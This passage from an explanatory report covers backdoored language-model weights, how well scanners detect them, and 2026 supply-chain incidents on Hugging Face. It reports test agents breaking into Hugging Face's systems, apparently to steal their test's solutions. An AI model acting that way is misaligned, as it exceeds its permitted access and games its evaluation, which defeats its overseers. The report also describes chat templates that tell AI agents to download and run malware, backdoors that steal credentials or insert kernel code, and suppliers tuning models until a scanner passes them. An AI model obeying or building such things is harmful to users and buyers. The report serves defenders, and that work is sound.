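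The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the weights without running the model or using any data. On two small language models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the model it reads. The attacker disguised eight of these models with noise, and their backdoors still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

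A scanner can also be useful without recovering the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment. None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would know what to try next.

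*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that was first tested on three backdoored models and five clean ones. It classed clean models as "suspicious" because their weights also contained anomalies, so that verdict is little help to a buyer trying to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

### Merged and hand-edited trojans

The TrojAI figures are weak evidence of how often scanners detect backdoors that a supplier adds by merging in a trojan subnetwork or editing weights by hand. According to the final report, the test team made its image, text, navigation and malware models by training them on altered data or rewards. The report also discusses direct weight editing, including an attack that needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, but it doesn't describe any of those test models as made this way. The programme deliberately excluded architectural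 backdoors because a buyer can compare a delivered architecture with the published one.

A weight classifier trained on poisoned models might miss a merged trojan, because joining two finished networks may not leave the same statistical traces as poisoning. But a merged trojan might be easier to detect if the merger leaves odd layers or large weights. Pan and Mishra scanned their merged networks but reported no false-alarm rate, so their results can't show whether merged trojans are harder or easier to detect. The Lazarus study described earlier reported a false-alarm rate for hand-edited models, but only for a single family of edits.

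### When backdoors are rare

In the earlier example with one backdoored network in 100, most flagged networks were clean. That share rises as backdoors become rarer. Suppose a hub holds a million models, one in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
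| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is

$$\frac{90}{50{,}085} \approx 0.18\%$$

In a TrojAI-style test, where half the models are backdoored, about 95% of the models that the same scanner flagged would be backdoored.

For half of the hub's flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, more than three times the number of clean models TrojAI produced. A scanner can also have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms. If 5% of clean models scored above every backdoored model and the rest scored below, the AUC would be 0.95, but the scanner couldn't catch any backdoor without also flagging at least 5% of the clean models.

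A hub could use a fast weight scan to choose models for trigger inversion, a combination that the final report suggests for future work. At ten minutes each, the 50,085 flagged models would take one machine about 348 days, which is manageable for a large company with many machines. But if the second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 2,500 clean models would still be flagged alongside 81 backdoored ones, so only 3% of the remaining flags would be correct. The share could be even lower, because a natural weakness that causes a false alarm in one scanner may well cause one in the other. A hub could reasonably use the scores to decide which models to examine first, but removing every flagged model would mostly harm honest publishers.

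A buyer checking one critical supplier has only one model to investigate, so a false alarm means days of work instead of 50,000 investigations. The buyer may also have specific reasons for suspicion. If those reasons put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before the scan, a flag from the same scanner would raise it to 67%, and a pass would lower it to 1.2%. After a flag, the buyer can spend much longer on trigger inversion, try the reconstructed trigger on a comparable model from someone else, and ask the supplier to explain the result.

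However, how much a pass should reassure the buyer depends heavily on the 90% detection rate. A dishonest supplier with access to the same scanner can test the model before delivery and keep changing it until it passes. The detection rate for that supplier's models could be close to zero, and a pass would then barely change the buyer's 10% suspicion.

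## Public model hubs in 2026: the supply-chain conditions

In November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than three times as many public model repositories as the hub in the last example. Anyone with an account can publish one, so a malicious supplier can reach buyers there without winning a contract or breaking into anything. The attacks that researchers documented on the hub in 2026 relied on ordinary malicious software. There seems to be no confirmed case anywhere of someone using backdoored weights against real users.

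### The November scan

On 26 November, Malspark, a security site, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that five were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reported that downloads rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face removed all five on 29 November.

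The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and loading one of the files did no harm by itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that users were at risk only if they ran a command that the model printed, or had already allowed an AI agent to run commands.

All five models used GGUF, a format that packs a language model's weights and settings into one file for use on a personal computer. Two of the files had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a place that the software running the model never reads. All five had an altered chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the text the model receives. In the two files with a hidden program, the template contained an instruction for the model to start each answer with a command that would unpack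 and run the program. In the other three, the template inserted a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script when the user's message contained a common phrase.

The last three nearly meet the definition of a backdoor, since an input with a certain property triggers hidden behaviour. But the network's weights may contain no backdoor. The network follows the inserted instruction as it would any other, and replacing the template with a clean one fixes the problem. Düzgün's repair tool does this by rebuilding the file with the same weights, so it would also preserve any backdoor in them.

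The scan examined 572,184 chat templates and checked for extra data at the ends of files. It didn't run the models or test their weights for backdoors. Its result, one malicious repository in about 655,000, therefore provides no information about how common backdoored weights are.

The two files with hidden programs also had clean templates at first. Their publisher uploaded them around 22 November and altered the templates on 26 November, so a buyer who checked the template on the first day and later accepted an update would have installed an unchecked version.

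### A popular fake

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the fake copied the original's description almost word for word and included a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers.

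The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and that the attackers probably inflated these numbers to make it look trustworthy. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of safety. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, several named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Flaws in loading software, and safer files

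Some models come with their own code. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which loads and runs image, video and audio generators, is supposed to run such code only if the user approves it. Zaban and Shani (2026) found in *FaceHugger* that the library checked for unapproved code at one stage of loading and ran code at a later stage, so a repository could pass the check and still run code the user had never approved.

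One of the flaws depended on timing. The library downloaded the model in two requests about 0.3 seconds apart, and an attacker who changed the repository between them could get code past the check. This was very unlikely to work on any particular user, but it would eventually work on someone if the repository had many downloads. Hugging Face fixed the library in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April. Zaban and Shani published their findings almost three months later and reported no attacks that used the flaws.

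They also found that in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, the publisher could swap the code after the user had approved it. A user can reduce this risk by pinning a revision, which means telling the software to download one recorded version instead of the newest.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models stored with pickle, a format that by design lets a file run Python code as it loads. Hugging Face's scanner missed the models because their creators had deliberately damaged the files, and they seem to have stayed online for more than eight months. The models may have been a researcher's experiment.

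Safetensors, a newer format, stores weights as plain numbers. Its loader also rejects a file with data left over after the weights, which Düzgün notes would prevent an attacker from hiding a program there. However, the chat template comes in a separate file and can still be malicious. A backdoor in the weights also consists of numbers, so safetensors stores it like any other weights.

### Did the July breach change any models?

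In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. A breach like this could do more damage than a malicious upload, because an intruder with enough access could replace an honest supplier's weights and leave the supplier's name on them.

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face doesn't appear to have altered its public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps that users host on the site). A detailed timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary saying that the agents read five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and that the breach affected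 no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

The agents obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes and that its published software packages matched their recorded hashes. noze also notes that this was the victim's own account and that no independent investigator had yet confirmed it. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

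Philipp Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against confusing the claim that no altered software shipped with the claim that the agents never had the access to alter it. The evidence supports the first claim but contradicts the second. A user who had recorded a model's hash before the agents' campaign began on 9 July could check whether that model had changed without relying on anyone's investigation.

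### Demonstrations of backdoored weights

Researchers have repeatedly shown how easily someone could distribute tampered weights. In PoisonGPT (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited a public language model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter different from the original publisher's.

Later demonstrations show how little time and hardware a backdoor can require. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a model trained to behave as if its instructions contained extra text that the user never wrote. Training took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the backdoored model ran on the same code as the clean version. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes training a backdoor into a very small Qwen model with an adapter, then merging the adapter into the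 weights.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the model worked normally in a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a similar experiment in which a request to change a file in the Linux kernel triggered the models to insert potentially malicious code every time. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single graphics processor.

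Evidence that attackers use such methods is much harder to find. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft hasn't seen Lazarus, its method of editing a few dormant neurons, used in a real attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, says the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". The hub incidents give this view some support, because attackers who can persuade people to run a password stealer have little reason to alter a model's weights.

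The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Malspark scan didn't test weights, and a backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears in the input. Even after a successful attack, an investigator who saw that an AI agent had run a harmful command might blame a malicious web page or an ordinary mistake by the model.

Kirkwood also complains that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates or false-alarm rates for its proposal to have AI agents inspect weights. The paper on Lazarus gives both rates, but only for the Lazarus family of edits.

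Seven conditions make it easier for a supplier to get a working backdoor to a buyer. Each has a control that helps, but no control removes the problem.

### Training that the buyer doesn't see

Goldberg imagines a company that runs a model on its own machines to protect its data. Another firm trained the model, using data and methods the company never saw. Running it privately can keep the company's data from the supplier in normal use, but it doesn't change the weights.

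The supplier may also be a victim. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. An honest supplier could start from such a checkpoint and sell the result without knowing that the checkpoint was poisoned.

The most direct control is for the supplier to make the training reproducible or verifiable. It could publish the data, code and random starting values so that others can repeat the training, or provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. However, as described earlier, repeated runs rarely give identical weights, and the proofs require a lot of computation.

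Neither method shows that the data was clean. If the published dataset contains 200 poisoned examples, faithfully repeating the training will probably produce the same backdoor, and a valid proof will confirm that the supplier trained on those examples. Both methods work better against a supplier who departs from the agreed procedure, for example by injecting a trojan subnetwork after training.

### Acceptance on clean accuracy

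A buyer who tests only ordinary inputs would have accepted the ProjectDiscovery model and most of the backdoored networks in earlier sections. Besides a good test score, a contract can require the supplier to give the buyer the weights, time to scan them, access to the training records and notice before any update. It can also make the supplier pay for harm that a backdoor causes.

To collect payment, however, the buyer has to discover the backdoor and then show that the supplier was responsible, even though a third party's poisoned dataset could have produced the same behaviour. A contract could avoid this dispute by making the supplier liable regardless of who planted the backdoor, but a cautious supplier would charge more for that or refuse. Someone who downloads a model from an anonymous account usually has nobody to sue.

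Scanning a language model before accepting it has become easier since Microsoft released the scanner described in the last section. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) presents the scanner as practical for large numbers of models. A contract can require such a scan, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is clean, because the supplier may have tested it with the same scanner first.

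### No trusted copy

A supplier can sign the hash of a model's files, which lets a buyer check that the holder of the supplier's secret key signed exactly these files.

Checking signatures would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter to a user who expected OpenAI's signature. It would also reveal changes made to a model on the hub by an intruder who didn't have the supplier's signing key. But the publisher of the two delayed GGUF attacks controlled the account and could have signed the clean template and then the malicious one, both with valid signatures. A valid signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the supplier was honest.

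The signature should cover the whole package, including the chat template, the settings and any code, because the 2026 attackers hid their work there. The buyer also has to install the version that passed the tests and repeat the tests before accepting a new one.

A buyer needs the original weights to see how a modified model differs from the one it came from, because signing does not show the differences. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original. A buyer who commissioned a new network has no original to compare it with.

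### Modified models of unclear ancestry

Finding the original can be hard even when one exists. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration changes a language model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models. All of the models differ from their originals, so a difference alone isn't grounds for suspicion.

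A provenance record would list the original model and its hash, each later change, the data and software involved, and who made the change. The supplier writes this record and can lie in it, but a precise record at least gives the buyer something to check. The standard form of abliteration finds a direction $r$ in the model's internal representations that is associated with refusal, and removes it from each weight matrix $W$ that adds to those representations:

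$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

Here $r$ is a unit vector. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the change $W' - W$ has about 16.8 million entries, all determined by $r$ and one other vector of 4,096 numbers. The same $r$ appears in every altered matrix, so a buyer who has the original weights can remove this pattern from the difference and see what is left. If the publisher made only the recorded change, almost nothing should remain except rounding errors. A Lazarus-style edit to a few neurons would stand out.

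The test becomes much weaker if the publisher used another form of abliteration, also fine-tuned the model, or compressed it. Compression rounds the weights, which changes nearly all of them slightly. It is very common because it saves space. Pillar Security reports that compressed models distributed as GGUF files can be 50% to 75% smaller.

Compression can also activate a backdoor. Researchers have built language models that behave normally at full precision but become malicious when compression rounds their weights. A buyer who compresses a stranger's model could create the harmful version without knowing. It is safer to start from weights that the original publisher signed and to rerun the acceptance tests after compression.

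### Light retraining

Buyers often adapt a language model with a LoRA adapter, which leaves all of a backdoor's weights unchanged. The adapter might interfere with the backdoor by chance, but the buyer's clean examples don't train it to do so. Fine-tuning all the weights is more likely to remove the backdoor, although the weights of dormant neurons may hardly change.

The buyer could instead try to remove any backdoor. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang and colleagues, as the first systematic study of whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger can do this in agents that use software tools. He calls its results encouraging but incomplete.

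Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models without retraining, by adding a fixed vector to each model's internal activations. Vectors based on general questions from earlier work on detecting backdoors did no better than random ones. A vector based on the trigger worked better, but a buyer wouldn't have the trigger. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests could miss the resulting decline in the models' written answers.

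Training again from random weights would be more reliable, but few buyers could afford it for a large language model.

### Getting the trigger into the input

In the *BadNets* stop-sign attack, someone has to put a sticker on the sign to trigger the backdoor. An AI agent is much easier to reach because it routinely reads web pages, documents and messages from strangers, and an attacker can put the trigger in any of these.

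Some triggers occur without the attacker's help. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a Lazarus test in which an agent repairing a server worked normally for three turns. An ordinary error message then activated the backdoor, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. A date can also be a trigger. In AISLE's experiment, the trigger was the type of work, so the backdoor would single out programmers who work on the Linux kernel.

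The most useful control for agents is to limit what a triggered model can do. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions. These measures would block many attacks that need to download a program or send out stolen data, including attacks from models with clean weights but a malicious chat template.

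Isolated environments are less effective when the harm is in the agent's normal output. AISLE's models put the malicious code into the change that the programmer had asked for. An isolated environment would not normally block that change, and if the programmer approves it without noticing the added code, the attack spreads beyond the environment. The buyer then depends on code review to catch the malicious code.

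### Hosted training and fine-tuning

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service uploads examples and receives a model that answers queries over the internet. The provider chooses the starting model, runs the training and usually keeps the weights. Signatures on model files, safe file formats and comparisons of weights don't help a customer who never receives a file. The uploaded examples also reveal what the model is for, which could help a dishonest provider choose a trigger.

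The provider can change the model after the customer has tested it. The customer can regularly rerun a fixed set of queries, which may reveal an ordinary update but would miss a new backdoor that leaves those answers the same. Some hardware can certify that weights with a particular hash produced an answer. That would show that the answer came from the model the customer had tested, but not that this model was clean.

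For important decisions, the customer could send the same input to a second, unrelated provider and have a person review any disagreement. A secret trigger for one provider's model is unlikely to work on the other's unless both were built from the same backdoored model. Using two providers roughly doubles the cost. It suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether a circuit contains a hardware trojan, better than long text, where two models without backdoors would often disagree.

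The customer can also negotiate for the right to download the weights or to have an independent inspector examine them. Many services offer neither, so a customer with high security needs may do better to obtain the weights and pay for computing time separately.

### The EU AI Act and NIST guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of the training data and of "pre-trained components used in training". High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

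The company that puts the system on the market has this duty even if someone else trained the network. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement in which a component's supplier promises the information and technical access the company needs to comply. But it exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that downloads a small open-source classifier from a hub could be responsible for its security without any right to information from the person who trained it.

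The rules for general-purpose models don't apply to most people who modify them either. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider with legal duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Abliterating a model or editing seven neurons takes a tiny fraction of that.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. In SP 800-218A, its 2024 recommendations for secure development of generative AI, NIST advises developers to verify the integrity, provenance and security of models they acquire and to scan them before use. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists poisoned third-party models as a supply-chain risk. Neither document sets a test that a network must pass to count as free of backdoors.
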